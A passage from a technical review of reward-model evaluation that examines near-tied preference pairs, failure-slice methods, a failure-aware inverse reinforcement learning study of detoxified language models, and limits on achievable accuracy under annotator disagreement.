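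Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6 percent of its pairs. Three newer models from the Skywork V2 series ranked seventh, ninth and tenth. The tenth, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with the judge on only 24.9 percent. Luo and colleagues report that the order differs substantially from that on RewardBench 2, although some models keep roughly the same place. Their most striking example is the last-placed model, which ranks much higher on RewardBench 2. They take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks can overstate how well a model handles new material. But the two tests also differ in their prompts, answers and judging, so the choice of pairs may explain only part of the change in order.

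The ten agreement rates average 49.9 percent, as expected if the two models being compared nearly always ordered a pair differently and one of them was right. A rate of 24.9 percent means that a model was wrong in about three-quarters of its disagreements with the particular models it was compared with, but it could still order most ordinary pairs correctly.

The ranking was stable across five runs with fresh prompts and answers, and much more stable than when the researchers picked ten pairs at random for each match-up. It could still depend on the rescaling, because one extreme score can shrink all of a model's other rescaled gaps towards zero. The largest discrepancies would then come from pairs on which its opponent is most confident, which helps the opponent if its confident judgements tend to be right. Selection by disagreement also misses errors that the models share. If both strongly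 favour the same wrong answer, their margins cancel, D is close to zero, and the pair never reaches the judge.

Luo and colleagues also used 4,500 pairs chosen in this way to train a reward model further. They report that its RewardBench 2 score rose by 3.1 points, from 56.8 to 59.9 percent. The starting figure is the plain average of the six category scores, but the same average after training is 58.0, a gain of only 1.2 points. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points on ties and 4.5 on mathematics, but fell by 5.4 on the Focus category.

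### From a list of errors to a shared cause

A failure slice is a list of pairs with low margins, and it may mix wrong labels, trick questions and several unrelated weaknesses. Most research on machine learning errors uses "slice" differently. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a group of examples that share an attribute, such as chest X-rays of patients without a drain. Such a group includes the examples that the model gets right, which a list of errors leaves out. If 80 percent of the pairs in a failure slice are about programming, for example, the model has a particular problem with programming only if such pairs make up a smaller share of the full test.

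Even a real concentration of errors doesn't show what caused them. All five reward models were near chance on one set of ETHICS pairs, but much of that failure came from how the test posed the question rather than from a gap in moral judgement. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to ask explicitly for a pleasant situation, accuracy on the normal version rose to between 69 and 79 percent.

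Slice discovery methods automatically search for groups with a shared attribute. Domino first uses a neural network to represent inputs and text descriptions as lists of numbers in the same space, with similar inputs close together. It then clusters inputs that are similar both in content and in how the model errs on them. Finally, it finds the phrase closest to each cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew of a group on which the model did badly because of rare examples, misleading correlations or wrong labels. Domino found the known group in 36 percent of the settings, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

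*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) clusters only the errors, so it is a natural second step after building a failure slice. It works on models that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as a bird's size, and then use those concepts to choose a label. It finds the concepts that most affect the wrong predictions and groups errors with similar concept mistakes. In one version of the experiments, on four image datasets with known problem groups, 83 to 100 percent of the most typical members of the best-matching clusters belonged to the known groups, compared with 41 to 86 percent for Domino.

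One of these datasets shows birds against land or water, and models are known to guess the type of bird from the background. Konforti and colleagues found that their model still classified about 80 percent of land birds on water correctly. One cluster of errors seemed to come from wrongly predicting "medium size", a feature that nearly always belonged to water birds in the data. To apply the method to preference pairs, someone would first have to label many pairs with concepts such as "contains code" or "refuses the request".

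In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such clusters lead people to the right diagnosis. They showed 15 computer science students images from a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of images and described in words where the model seemed to fail. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random errors. The researchers then found other images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than on the same type of object in general.

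| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Reading random errors is much like reading an unsorted failure slice, and in this study it led to a wrong description about two-thirds of the time.

For the Domino and PlaneSpot sets, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall (60 percent against 61 percent). Three students saw each set, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot sets. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the errors within a group, so the group looks like a weakness even when the model handles most of its members well. Someone who suspects from a failure slice that a reward model fails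 on polite refusals can check by collecting other pairs with polite refusals, whatever their margins, and measuring the model's accuracy on them.

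## The failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning study

Patel and colleagues tried to recover the reward behind a language model that had learned to avoid toxic text. They had trained the model themselves and knew its true reward, so they could check how close each recovered reward came. Their method, failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, concentrates on the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally during training.

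### Pairs from before and after detoxification

The study trained four small language models, with between 135 million and 410 million parameters, to continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead to toxic text. A public toxicity classifier scored the continuations, and those with low toxicity scores received high rewards.

For each model, Patel and colleagues then built 20,000 preference pairs. Each pair contains two continuations of the same prompt, one from the model before this training and one from the model after it. They always labeled the continuation from after training as the preferred one, though nobody compared the two.

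Some of these labels must be wrong. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same group, used the same classifier and several of the same models. On high-risk prompts, 12 to 26 percent of continuations were toxic before training, and for most models 2 percent or less were afterwards. The table shows how 20,000 pairs would break down at toxicity rates of 20 percent before training and 2 percent after, if the two continuations in each pair were toxic independently of each other.

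| Before training | After training | Pairs | What the label is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Harmless | 3,920 | Correct |
| Harmless | Toxic | 320 | Wrong |
| Harmless | Harmless | 15,680 | Little or no contrast in toxicity |
| Toxic | Toxic | 80 | Little or no contrast in toxicity |

A reward model that judged toxicity perfectly would order the 3,920 pairs in the first row correctly and by wide margins. It would contradict the label on the 320 reversed pairs and give nearly equal scores within each remaining pair. The 4,000 pairs with its lowest margins would therefore include none from the first row. Training on failures can improve a reward model's judgment of toxicity only while the model still gets wrong some pairs that really differ in toxicity.

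Anyone with access to both versions of a language model could also estimate the reward from their probabilities. Rearranging the formula for ideal training gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

This estimate would describe what the model learned, including any departures from the classifier, and would have been a useful comparison for the recovered rewards.

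### The base path and the correction path

The reward model has two parts. A ready-made text encoder turns a continuation into a list of numbers, and a small two-layer network turns that list into a score. Patel and colleagues trained it with two standard objectives:

- **Maximum margin** asks for a margin of at least M on every pair. They set M to 0.8.
- **Maximum entropy** minimises log(1 + exp(−margin / τ)), where τ is a number called the temperature. They set τ to 1, which gives the Bradley-Terry loss.

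The failure-aware versions keep the ordinary objective as a base path and add a correction path for failures. The correction can require a larger margin, multiply the loss by a weight, or lower the temperature.

Either the margin rule or the label rule identifies failures. The label rule flags continuations whose score has the wrong sign. The margin rule starts by flagging the 20 percent of pairs with the lowest margins, and this share falls to zero over 100 rounds.

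An earlier result from the same group shows how much the label rule depends on where zero falls. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) recovered a reward that gave harmless sentences an average score of 11.1 and toxic ones 1.1. The reward separated the two kinds fairly well, but a rule that expects toxic text to score below zero would probably flag more than half of the toxic sentences as misjudged.

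The weight on failures starts at 10 and decays exponentially, which amplifies faulty labels early on. In the invented example, the 320 reversed pairs make up 1.6 percent of the data. If all of them are among the 4,000 pairs that the margin rule selects, and each selected pair counts ten times, they receive 5.7 percent of the total weight. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the margin rule may mistake an ambiguous preference for an error.

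Shrinking the share of pairs counted as failures limits this damage, because the reward model receives fewer corrections as it improves. In the last round no pair counts as a failure, so the training objective is the ordinary one again. Any remaining benefit must come from earlier rounds.

### Does a stricter margin make the reward less ambiguous?

Patel and colleagues argue that failures rule out rewards that fit the easy pairs but are wrong elsewhere, and they offer a theorem in support. It applies to linear rewards, where the score is a weighted sum of features of the text. Let θ be the list of weights and x_i the difference in features between the preferred answer and the other answer in pair i. The margin is then θ·x_i, and the ordinary method accepts every θ that satisfies

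θ·x_i ≥ M for every pair i

The failure-aware method replaces M with a larger number, M_fail, for the failures. The paper is correct that the new set of acceptable weights lies inside the old set, because any weights that meet the stricter requirements also meet the ordinary ones.

A smaller set of weights can still contain every ordering that the larger set contained. Take any θ that meets the ordinary demands and multiply it by k = M_fail / M. For every pair,

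(kθ)·x_i = k(θ·x_i) ≥ kM = M_fail

The rescaled weights satisfy all the stricter constraints and rank every possible answer exactly as θ did. So if some linear reward fits all the pairs, the stricter margin doesn't eliminate any ordering.

For example, let the reward be a × (freedom from insults) + b × (freedom from threats). The preferred answer is better by one unit on insults in the first pair and by one unit on threats in the second. With M = 1, the weights must satisfy a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1. If the second pair is a failure and M_fail is 2, b must be at least 2. This excludes a = 3, b = 1 but still allows a = 6, b = 2, which gives the same ranking.

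The diameter and volume of the acceptable set are infinite before and after the change, because any acceptable weights stay acceptable when multiplied by a number above 1. Yet Patel and colleagues conclude that measures of ambiguity such as these must fall, even though they note in an appendix that the size of the margin is arbitrary, since it can be rescaled together with the weights.

The later theorem would have some force if it limited the size of the weights, as the algorithm that Joselowitz and colleagues published does. In the example, suppose a² + b² can be at most 9. The ratio a/b can then lie anywhere between 0.35 and 2.83 under the ordinary demands, but only between 0.35 and 1.12 under the stricter ones, which eliminates many orderings.

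The method may exclude the true reward. If insults truly matter twice as much as threats, the largest weights allowed are about a = 2.7 and b = 1.3, so b falls short of the required 2. Both labels are correct, but the method requires a wide margin and the second pair is fairly close. A wrong label excludes the true reward even without a limit on the weights, because the true margin on that pair is negative and multiplying it by a positive number can't change its sign.

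For the maximum entropy objective, the theorem concerns the set of weights whose total loss is at most some level η. Multiplying the loss on failures by a number above 1 raises the total, so fewer weights keep it within η. The proof never uses the fact that the selected pairs are failures, so the set would also shrink if the loss on easy pairs were multiplied instead. Adding 0.1 to the loss everywhere would shrink the set too, without providing any information about the reward.

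Patel and colleagues mistakenly state in their proof that lowering the temperature τ raises the loss at every margin. It does so only when the margin is negative. Going from τ = 1 to τ = 0.5 raises the loss from 0.744 to 0.798 at a margin of −0.1, but lowers it from 0.644 to 0.598 at a margin of 0.1. Lowering τ can therefore enlarge the set of acceptable weights. With a single pair and η = 0.62, the same change reduces the margin needed to bring the loss below η from 0.15 to 0.08.

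A better argument for using near-ties is that they can give more information about the weights. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the information a pair gives about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the true probability of the labelled preference. This is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.05 when p is 0.95, so a near-tie gives roughly as much information as five confident comparisons with similar feature differences. The argument supports a two-sided rule, because p(1 − p) is equally low when p is 0.05. It also assumes that people, or whatever produces the labels, choose between close answers with those probabilities.

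### STARC, a distance between rewards

To measure how close a recovered reward comes to the true one, Patel and colleagues use STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison". Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed it as a family of distances that ignore harmless differences between rewards. The calculation has three steps:

1. Remove changes that never affect which behaviour the reward favours.
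2. Divide each reward by a measure of its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order, a policy being any rule for choosing what to do. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward. Let J₁(A) be the average true reward that policy A earns and J₂(A) the average learned reward. If the learned reward rates B at least as highly as A, then

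J₁(A) − J₁(B) ≤ U · (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) · distance

where U is a fixed constant. They prove a matching lower bound too, so that a large distance means some choice between policies really would go badly wrong. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the true reward lost, against 0.78 for an earlier measure called EPIC.

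For a model that writes a single answer to each prompt, the first step must remove the free constant for each prompt. One way is to subtract the average score of the answers to that prompt. Patel and colleagues instead subtract the average over all the outputs in the test:

s = (r − average of r) / (sum of |r − average of r|)

distance = sum of |s_learned − s_true|

This distance runs from 0, when the scores differ only in scale and overall level, to 2, when one set of scores is the reverse of the other. Two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would be about 1.41 apart.

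Because the formula uses one overall average, it penalises differences that should not count. For example, two prompts might each have two answers, with true scores of 2 and 0 for both prompts and learned scores of 3 and 1 for the first prompt and 1 and −1 for the second. Every learned margin is right, so a true STARC distance would be zero, but the printed formula gives 1.0. With two answers per prompt, subtracting each prompt's average leaves plus or minus half the margin, so the correct calculation would amount to comparing the two sets of margins after rescaling.

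The appendix gives a different formula under the same name. It finds the rescaled version of the true scores that best matches the learned scores, then averages the squared differences. Multiplying all the learned scores by ten makes this measure a hundred times larger. A reward model that gives every text the same score can get arbitrarily close to zero, because shrinking the true scores towards a constant produces an almost perfect match. The main text labels its formula as the L1 version of STARC, so the published figures probably come from the main-text formula.

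### Better classification, worse distance

The main results are for Pythia-410M, the largest of the four models. F1 combines the share of texts assigned to a class that belong there with the share of texts in that class that the model identifies. It depends on a cut-off score, which Patel and colleagues chose on the training data. AUC, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the better class scores higher than a randomly chosen text from the other. Higher values are better for F1 and AUC, and lower values are better for STARC distance.

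| Objective | Rule for failures | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | None | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum margin | Label rule | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Maximum margin | Margin rule | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Maximum entropy | None | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Maximum entropy | Label rule | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Maximum entropy | Margin rule | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

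The margin rule with maximum entropy is the best classifier and beats its baseline by 4.2 points on F1 and 3.7 on AUC. With maximum margin, the gain is 2.3 points on F1 and only 0.4 on AUC.

The margin rule has the highest STARC error in the table, at 0.850 and 0.822 against baselines of 0.686 and 0.709. Patel and colleagues write that it has the lowest error and reduces it by up to 24 percent compared with the baselines, but the table shows a 24 percent increase, from 0.686 to 0.850. The largest reduction from a baseline is 11 percent, with the label rule.

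If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a distance of 0.628 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.80 with the true reward, and 0.850 to about 0.64.

The classification gain and the larger distance could well both be real. F1 and AUC depend on which texts score higher than others, whereas STARC also depends on the spacing of the scores. The margin rule keeps pushing apart the pairs with the lowest margins, and many of these are probably two harmless continuations with nearly equal true scores. Separating them would distort the spacing without making the classification of toxic and harmless text much worse. Nothing in the label rule pushes apart two harmless continuations that already score above zero.

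This weakens one of the study's main claims, that the method recovers the true reward more faithfully without outside supervision. Only the label rule came closer to the true reward, and it needs a toxicity label for every continuation. The margin rule, which needs no such labels, moved further from the true reward.

Patel and colleagues also report that results vary less between training runs with their method, and take this as a sign that fewer rewards fit the data. In the table's STARC results, however, all four failure-aware versions vary more than their baselines, by factors of about 3.5 to 18.

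In an appendix, Patel and colleagues say that their failure-slice analysis calculates classification and distance measures on misclassified pairs and near-ties alone, but the results section does not report these results. It instead counts the test items that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. Readers cannot work out from these counts how accurate either method is on near-ties, or whether its scores there are closer to the true reward.

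These results cover one task and models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Across the four models, accuracy and STARC improved up to 360 million parameters and got slightly worse at 410 million. Patel and colleagues sensibly don't infer a trend from this. The models also come from three families, so they differ in more than size.

### What happens when most pairs show no contrast

In another experiment, Patel and colleagues kept the total number of pairs fixed and varied the share that matched a toxic continuation with a harmless one. Most of the remaining pairs had two harmless continuations. The researchers trained every method on each mix, using five random seeds, and measured STARC on the training data.

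With few or no toxic-to-harmless pairs, all methods did badly, and the failure-aware method matched the baselines or did slightly worse. Once the data included a moderate share of such pairs, the failure-aware method improved fastest and reached the lowest distance. This fits the invented example. When almost every pair compares two harmless texts, the pairs with the lowest margins have little to do with toxicity, and concentrating on them mostly amplifies chance differences.

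The pair-mix result is harder to reconcile with the main table, where the margin rule raises the STARC distance well above the baselines. The pair-mix experiment measures the distance on training data, while the table reports it on test data, so overfitting could explain some of the difference. The two experiments may also use different rules for finding failures.

Joselowitz and colleagues had seen a similar effect on a much simpler task, where a language model completes sentences such as "The neighbour is …" with a toxic or harmless adjective. When they kept the toxic examples fixed and added harmless ones, precision and the agreement between the recovered ranking and the true one both fell. Both improved when they instead added toxic examples to a fixed set of harmless ones. They suggest that the extra harmless examples were redundant or made the labels more ambiguous.

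The share of informative pairs is therefore worth checking before using the method on a new task. A classifier can count them for toxicity, but for a quality such as helpfulness, someone would have to read a sample of the pairs and judge how many show a clear difference.

### The Alignment Auditor: many plausible rewards instead of one

Joselowitz and colleagues had also shown that many different reward models can fit the same data. They saved the reward model after each of 60 rounds of training and found eight versions that classified toxic text about equally well, with F1 above 0.80, but gave very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. They suggested limiting the range of scores, or letting developers choose the version that suits their purpose.

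The Alignment Auditor, which Bou and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, keeps track of all the plausible rewards at once. It uses a linear reward and starts from a normal distribution centred on zero for each weight. It then gives more probability to weights that make the labels more likely under the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so the method approximates it with a separate normal distribution for each weight. It works through the data in five equal parts, using the distribution from each part as the starting point for the next.

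Bou and colleagues treat the trained model as a noisy source of preferences, so they expect some of its outputs to be worse than the outputs paired with them. The Bradley-Terry model can tolerate an occasional wrong label of this kind, and the Auditor gives no extra weight to pairs it misjudges.

The average recovered reward ordered 75 percent of the toxicity pairs as labelled for a model with 1 billion parameters, and 77 percent for one with 8 billion. On a separate test of helpfulness, the figure was about 73 percent for both. The toxicity results are higher than toxicity alone would seem to allow. If only 26 percent of pairs had a clear contrast and the rest were ordered at random, accuracy could reach at most 63 percent. The recovered reward must also reflect other differences between the two models' texts, which might be milder rudeness that the classifier counts as harmless or accidental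 changes of style from training.

To show that ambiguity falls, Bou and colleagues track the total spread of the distribution over the five rounds, measured as the logarithm of the product of all the variances. This was −196 after a single-round analysis and −897 after the sequential one, while accuracy was almost the same, at 76.0 and 75.2 percent. The drop is large because it adds up over many weights. If the features are the 2,048 values in the hidden layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, a typical variance fell by only about 29 percent.

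The spread would also have fallen if the labels had been random. At the best fit of this approximation, the variance v of each weight follows

1 / v_new = 1 / v_old + α² · Σ (average of p(1 − p)) · x²

where α is a fixed scale, x is the difference in that feature between the two answers, and the sum runs over the new pairs. None of the added terms can be negative, whichever answer the label favours, so each round makes the distribution narrower. Coin-flip labels would keep p near one half, where p(1 − p) is greatest, and could narrow it especially fast. A narrow distribution shows that the method has settled on a reward, which may or may not be the right one.

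The uncertainty is more useful for spotting unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected outputs. The spread of plausible rewards for a text identified them with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the average reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this spread and a text's distance from the training data, which is unsurprising because, with a linear reward, the spread is itself a weighted distance from the centre of that data.

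The study's figures for the reliability of its pairwise probabilities need checking. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A wrongly ordered pair has a predicted probability below one half, so its squared gap is more than 0.25. With a quarter of the pairs wrong, the average must be above 0.06, yet the reported score for the smaller model is 0.053. The probabilities may come from a later adjustment that moved some wrongly ordered pairs above one half.

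A distribution over rewards can separate two kinds of near-tie that look identical under a single reward. Suppose three rewards are equally plausible, and they give margins of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 on one pair of answers and 3, 0 and −3 on another. For both pairs, the average margin is zero and the predicted preference is fifty-fifty, which is one bit of uncertainty. On the first pair, all three rewards score the answers about equally, so the differences between the rewards account for only about 0.001 of that bit. On the second pair, they account for 0.48. More comparisons like the second would help identify the right reward, while more like the first would mostly confirm that the answers are close.

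## What a near-tie is, and how accurate a model can be on one

A pair counts as a near-tie if a reward model gives its two answers close scores, whether the answers are equally good or the scores fail to reflect an obvious difference between them. Only the second case is a fault in the model, but a failure slice includes both.

### Four reasons for nearly equal scores

Some pairs of answers are equally good. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give a less artificial example from a public set of chatbot comparisons. Someone wants to buy a suit and doesn't know how to start. One answer asks about the price range, and the other suggests starting with the size and asks for measurements. These two answers should also get close scores.

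In other pairs, one answer is only slightly better. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) created such pairs by generating a video twice from the same prompt, once with 50 rounds of noise removal and once with fewer. When the second video had 8 rounds, people agreed that the first looked better in 84 percent of the pairs they judged. When it had 16, the difference was smaller, and the accuracy of eight of the nine reward models fell by 7 to 14 points. Close scores are appropriate when the difference is small, and scoring the worse video slightly higher is a minor error.

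People may also disagree. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes two summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States. Both ask whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, and the longer summary also asks for the best route. The 22 annotators split 11 to 11. A near-tie is correct here if the score is meant to predict what people in general prefer, and a failure only if it is meant to predict the taste of a particular person or group. The votes alone don't show whether each half felt strongly or all 22 saw little difference and guessed.

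A model can also miss a difference that people notice immediately. Li and colleagues cut videos into six segments and shuffled them. People preferred the original in every pair they judged, but the best of the nine reward models scored the original higher in only 60.8 percent. Another of the models, LiFT, wrongly gave both versions exactly the same score in about 72 percent of the pairs.

Comparing several reward models only partly separates these cases. Wang and colleagues trained ten models on the same comparisons, and all ten gave the suit pair a margin close to zero. Their average margin was also zero for two answers about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One answer lists several themes, while the other drifts into general remarks about poverty. Liu and colleagues present this pair as a tie, but many readers would probably prefer the list. Models trained on the same data can miss the same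 differences, so their agreement doesn't prove that two answers are equally good.

### The highest accuracy any model can reach

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is right and the better answer in a pair has a true score advantage of d. One person will then label the better answer as preferred with probability σ(d). A model that gives both answers their true scores always ranks the better one higher, so it matches that person's label with the same probability. No model can do better on average, because ranking the other answer higher would match the label less often.

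| True gap | Limit with one label per pair | Limit with the majority of five labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 72% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 99% |

Extra labels help a lot when the gap is moderate but very little when it is tiny. At a gap of 0.2, each pair would need roughly 270 labels for the majority to favour the better answer 95 percent of the time.

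For a set of pairs, the limit is the average of σ(d). If the true gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a perfect model would match 56 percent of single labels. In a test of 100 pairs, chance alone typically moves the result by about five points, so the test could barely distinguish this model from random guessing.

This limit depends on the true gaps, but a failure slice contains pairs that the reference model scored almost equally. A high score on these pairs is therefore more informative than a low one. If a candidate model matches 70 percent of fresh labels on a large set of near-ties, the average of σ(d) must be at least about 70 percent, so many of the pairs must have clear differences that the reference model missed. A score of 52 percent could mean either that the answers are nearly equal or that the candidate is poor.

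Researchers often know only how often two annotators agree. If a share p of people prefer one answer, two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When the average agreement over all pairs is a, the highest possible accuracy against one label lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For a given rate of agreement between annotators, the limit on a model's accuracy is lowest if everyone agrees on some pairs and splits evenly on the rest, and highest if every pair is equally clear. The InstructGPT annotators agreed 72.6 percent of the time, which puts the limit between 72.6 and 83.6 percent. Their reward models' accuracy of 72.4 percent could therefore be almost at the limit or 11 points below it. Gooding and Mansoor cite researchers comparing summaries who agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80 percent on the easiest. Those rates give limits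 of 65 to 77 percent and 80 to 89 percent.

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, uses panels of five raters to estimate the highest accuracy a model can reach. The first estimate is the average share of a panel that sided with its majority, 74.1 percent. The second gives full credit for pairs with clear agreement and half credit for ambiguous ones, which comes to 76.7 percent. According to the paper, accuracy above 78 percent probably comes from leaked test data or faulty labels.

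That warning is too strict. If every pair were equally clear, each rater would need to choose the better design about 69 percent of the time to produce the 74.1 percent average. A model that always chose the better design would then match the panel's majority on about 82 percent of pairs. The 74.1 percent average also overstates how much the raters agreed, since five people choosing at random would, on average, put 69 percent of their votes on the majority side. The paper's advice to report accuracy separately for each level of agreement is sound.

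### Why small gaps are also harder to learn

Accuracy falls on close pairs in practice too. When Meta developed its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, annotators graded how much better the preferred answer was. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, with these results:

| Reward model and test | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
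|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model on safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety model on helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

The helpfulness model beat the safety model on the helpfulness test by 16.1 points for the clearest pairs but only 2.5 for the closest. A test of only close pairs would have made two very different models look almost the same.

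Pukdee and colleagues explain why small true margins are hard to learn even without noise in the test labels. If the true margin is 0.3 and the learned margin is off by less than 0.3, the model still orders the pair correctly. The same error would be enough to reverse a pair with a true margin of 0.1. From this they derive a lower bound on accuracy, which holds with high probability for every positive k:

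accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a true margin of at least k) − C / (k² · λ)

C shrinks as the training data grow, and λ is larger when the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. Halving k adds pairs to the first term but quadruples the second.

They tested this on artificial data with 16 items. In one version, a small neural network determined the items' true scores. The other version kept the same order but spaced the scores evenly, at least 0.125 apart. Models trained on the evenly spaced version ordered more pairs correctly, especially when they had few training comparisons. The advantage was even larger on the 10 percent and 30 percent of pairs with the smallest true margins, where these models needed much less data to reach the same accuracy.

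Pukdee and colleagues counted a pair as correct if the model matched the true order, so the limit of σ(d) applies to their training labels but not to their accuracy figures. In the evenly spaced version, a single label favours the better item 53 percent of the time for neighbouring items and 87 percent for the two furthest apart. A model needs many such labels to learn the order of neighbours. Even after learning it perfectly, the model would match only 53 percent of new labels on those pairs.

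In another experiment, they multiplied all the true scores by a constant. When the constant was small, the margins were too small for the model to learn the order well, and choosing more informative comparisons didn't help.

### When labels conceal a clear difference

Annotators can split almost evenly on two answers that aren't close in quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are close in value from pairs whose difference is hard to detect with limited attention. Suppose hurried annotators compare two long answers, one of which contains a serious factual error. One annotator in ten notices the error and chooses the other answer, while the rest guess. The better answer gets 55 percent of the votes, the same share it would get if the true gap were only 0.2. Collecting more votes from equally hurried annotators would give the same 55 percent and wouldn't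 reveal the larger gap.

People can agree more often when they judge more carefully. The researchers in Gooding and Mansoor's example reached about 95 percent agreement after discussing the comparisons. Some may have persuaded the others, but the rise is large enough that many of the first disagreements were probably oversights. Before treating a group of near-ties as equally good answers, researchers could ask a few people to check a sample slowly and point out specific differences.

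Xing also found cycles too strong to be sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. No single set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so the σ(d) limit is only approximate for such data.

Estimates of label noise often combine mistakes with close calls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) applied Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspect labels, to public preference datasets and estimated that the share of noisy labels ranged from very small to nearly 50 percent. Cleanlab flags labels to which a trained model gives a low probability, so it can flag a sincere minority opinion on a close pair as well as a mistake. People also disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, according to the paper. Label noise is therefore likely to be concentrated among near-ties, and a single noise rate for a dataset understates the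 noise among them.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate errors from disagreement. It filters out logically inconsistent labels but keeps differences of judgement, as when one annotator grades two answers "good" and "normal" and another grades them "good" and "bad". Both annotators prefer the same answer, so this example doesn't cover people with opposite preferences.

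Opposite preferences are easier to handle when each pair has several labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assembled four public datasets with several labels per pair, each containing roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and used the share of votes as the training label. Researchers can also test a model against these shares by measuring how far its predicted probability is from the actual vote. For the road-trip summaries, a prediction of 50 percent would be perfect, whereas the model's score on ordinary accuracy would depend on whose label the dataset kept.

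### Letting annotators call a tie

*SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for video, argues that forcing people to choose between similar videos adds noise because they break ties subjectively. Grading each video separately doesn't necessarily solve this. In one grading trial the paper cites, agreement was below 0.1, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Statisticians have long had models for comparisons with a third outcome. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces them from Glenn and David in 1960 through Rao and Kupper in 1967 to Davidson in 1970. Liu and colleagues apply the Rao-Kupper version to reward learning. For a true gap d in favour of answer A, the probabilities are

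P(A preferred) = σ(d − log θ)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

The number θ controls how readily people call a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. At θ = 5, people call a tie between equal answers two-thirds of the time. With a gap of 1 in A's favor, they prefer A 35 percent of the time, prefer B 7 percent of the time and call a tie 58 percent of the time.

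If the dataset doesn't allow ties and people break them at random, A gets half of the 58 percent that would have been ties and wins 64 percent of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model turns 64 percent into a gap of 0.58, although the true gap is 1. A true gap of 3 would shrink to 2.15. The shrinkage never changes the order, so it doesn't lower accuracy, but it moves more pairs inside any fixed near-tie threshold.

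Liu and colleagues call the shrinkage a bias, but whether it is one depends on what the margin is used for, since 0.58 correctly predicts how people choose when they have to pick one answer. A worse problem arises if people don't break ties at random. If they tend to pick the longer of two equal answers, for example, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to favour length.

*Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that ordinary Bradley-Terry training often gives tied pairs large margins, while the version with ties keeps their margins near zero. Even an explicit tie can be ambiguous, though. *Interpretable Feature Discovery* points out that the classical models treat a tie as a sign that two items are nearly equal, but the third outcome in its own data can equally mean that a feature didn't stand out.

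### Tests in which equal scores are correct

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, include a category called Ties, with 102 prompts that each have one or more correct answers and several wrong ones. "Name a color of the rainbow" is one of them. The score for a prompt has two parts:

- **Accuracy**, worth 0.6, requires every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one.
- **Margin**, worth 0.4, requires the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest wrong one to exceed the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers.

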